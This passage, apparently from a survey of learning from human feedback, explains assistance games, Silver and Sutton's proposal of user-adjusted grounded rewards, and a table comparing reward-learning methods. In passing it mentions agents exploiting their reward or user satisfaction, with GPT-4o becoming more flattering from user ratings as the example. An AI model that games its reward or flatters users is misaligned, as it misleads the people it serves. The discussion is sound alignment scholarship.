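R and H can't conflict in an assistance game, because H is only evidence about R. When they seem to, either the robot has the wrong idea of R or the trainer has made a mistake, and the robot needs a good model of the trainer to weigh these explanations by their probabilities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the robot should infer from a human's action depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done in other cases. The robot also can't learn a reward that is missing from Θ. If the trainer dislikes the wet floor in C but the robot has considered only vases, it will avoid vases even in dry rooms and keep walking through puddles.

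Until recently, assistance games could be solved only for very small problems. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten possible rewards or fewer, while its own environment has around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human and the assistant both learn over repeated rounds. The human changes policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. The algorithms are efficient, and their reward comes close to a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies in hindsight would earn.

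### Feedback that chooses the reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) criticise training in which people judge an action before seeing its consequences, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They also object that such training avoided value functions by "invoking human experts in place of machine-estimated values". This is true of TAMER and DPO, but PPO with a reward model still has a critic, which is a learned value function.

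They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened in the world. A person can provide these too, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good rather than judging the recipe. For an agent that serves many users, they propose a reward function that selects and combines measured signals to suit each user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, the function might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the function over time. They describe this as two-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals as the reward below it.

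When user feedback conflicts with the current reward, it overrides that reward only gradually. Suppose the agent in the corridor gets 10 for reaching the goal and loses w for breaking a vase. It takes the detour once w is above 0.9. If w starts at 0 and the user's complaint after each broken vase raises it by 0.2, the agent breaks five vases before it changes its route. Correction by complaint is therefore less suitable for harm that nobody can undo. Silver and Sutton say that people can often correct a misaligned reward step by step in this way, but that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. If no sensor detects broken vases, for example, no value of w will help.

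The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain which signal should dominate when two disagree, or how to stop the agent from exploiting the reward. An agent can also exploit user satisfaction. OpenAI found, for example, that ratings from ChatGPT users probably helped make GPT-4o more flattering.

Below the top level, the proposal is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent evaluates and improves its policy for its current reward function, R. Human influence becomes part of R instead of fading out as it does in action biasing.

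| Method | What happens to R | Evaluation | Improvement | Is it an extension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Gains a bonus that leaves the best policies unchanged | As before, with the bonus | As before | Yes |
| Action biasing or control sharing, with fading β | Unchanged | As before | As before, but the person also steers the choice of action | Yes |
| Permanent βH | Becomes R + βH | As before, for the new sum | As before | Of the algorithm, but with a new objective |
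| Reward model fitted to preferences | Replaced by Ĥ | As before, for a reward that may change | As before | Only of the learning loop |
| COACH | Not used | Done by the trainer | Policy gradient, with her feedback as the advantage | In part, since a person replaces the critic |
| TAMER | Not used | Predicts her next response, with no look-ahead | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ | No, except as the special case γ = 0 |
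| DPO | Implicit in the policy | None | Fits the policy to fixed comparisons | No, it replaces the loop |
| Assistance game | Kept, but hidden from the robot | Averages over the robot's beliefs about R | Finds policies for both players | Yes, with a second player |
| Grounded rewards that the user adjusts | Built from measured signals | As before, for the current reward | As before | Yes, with a slower loop that changes R |
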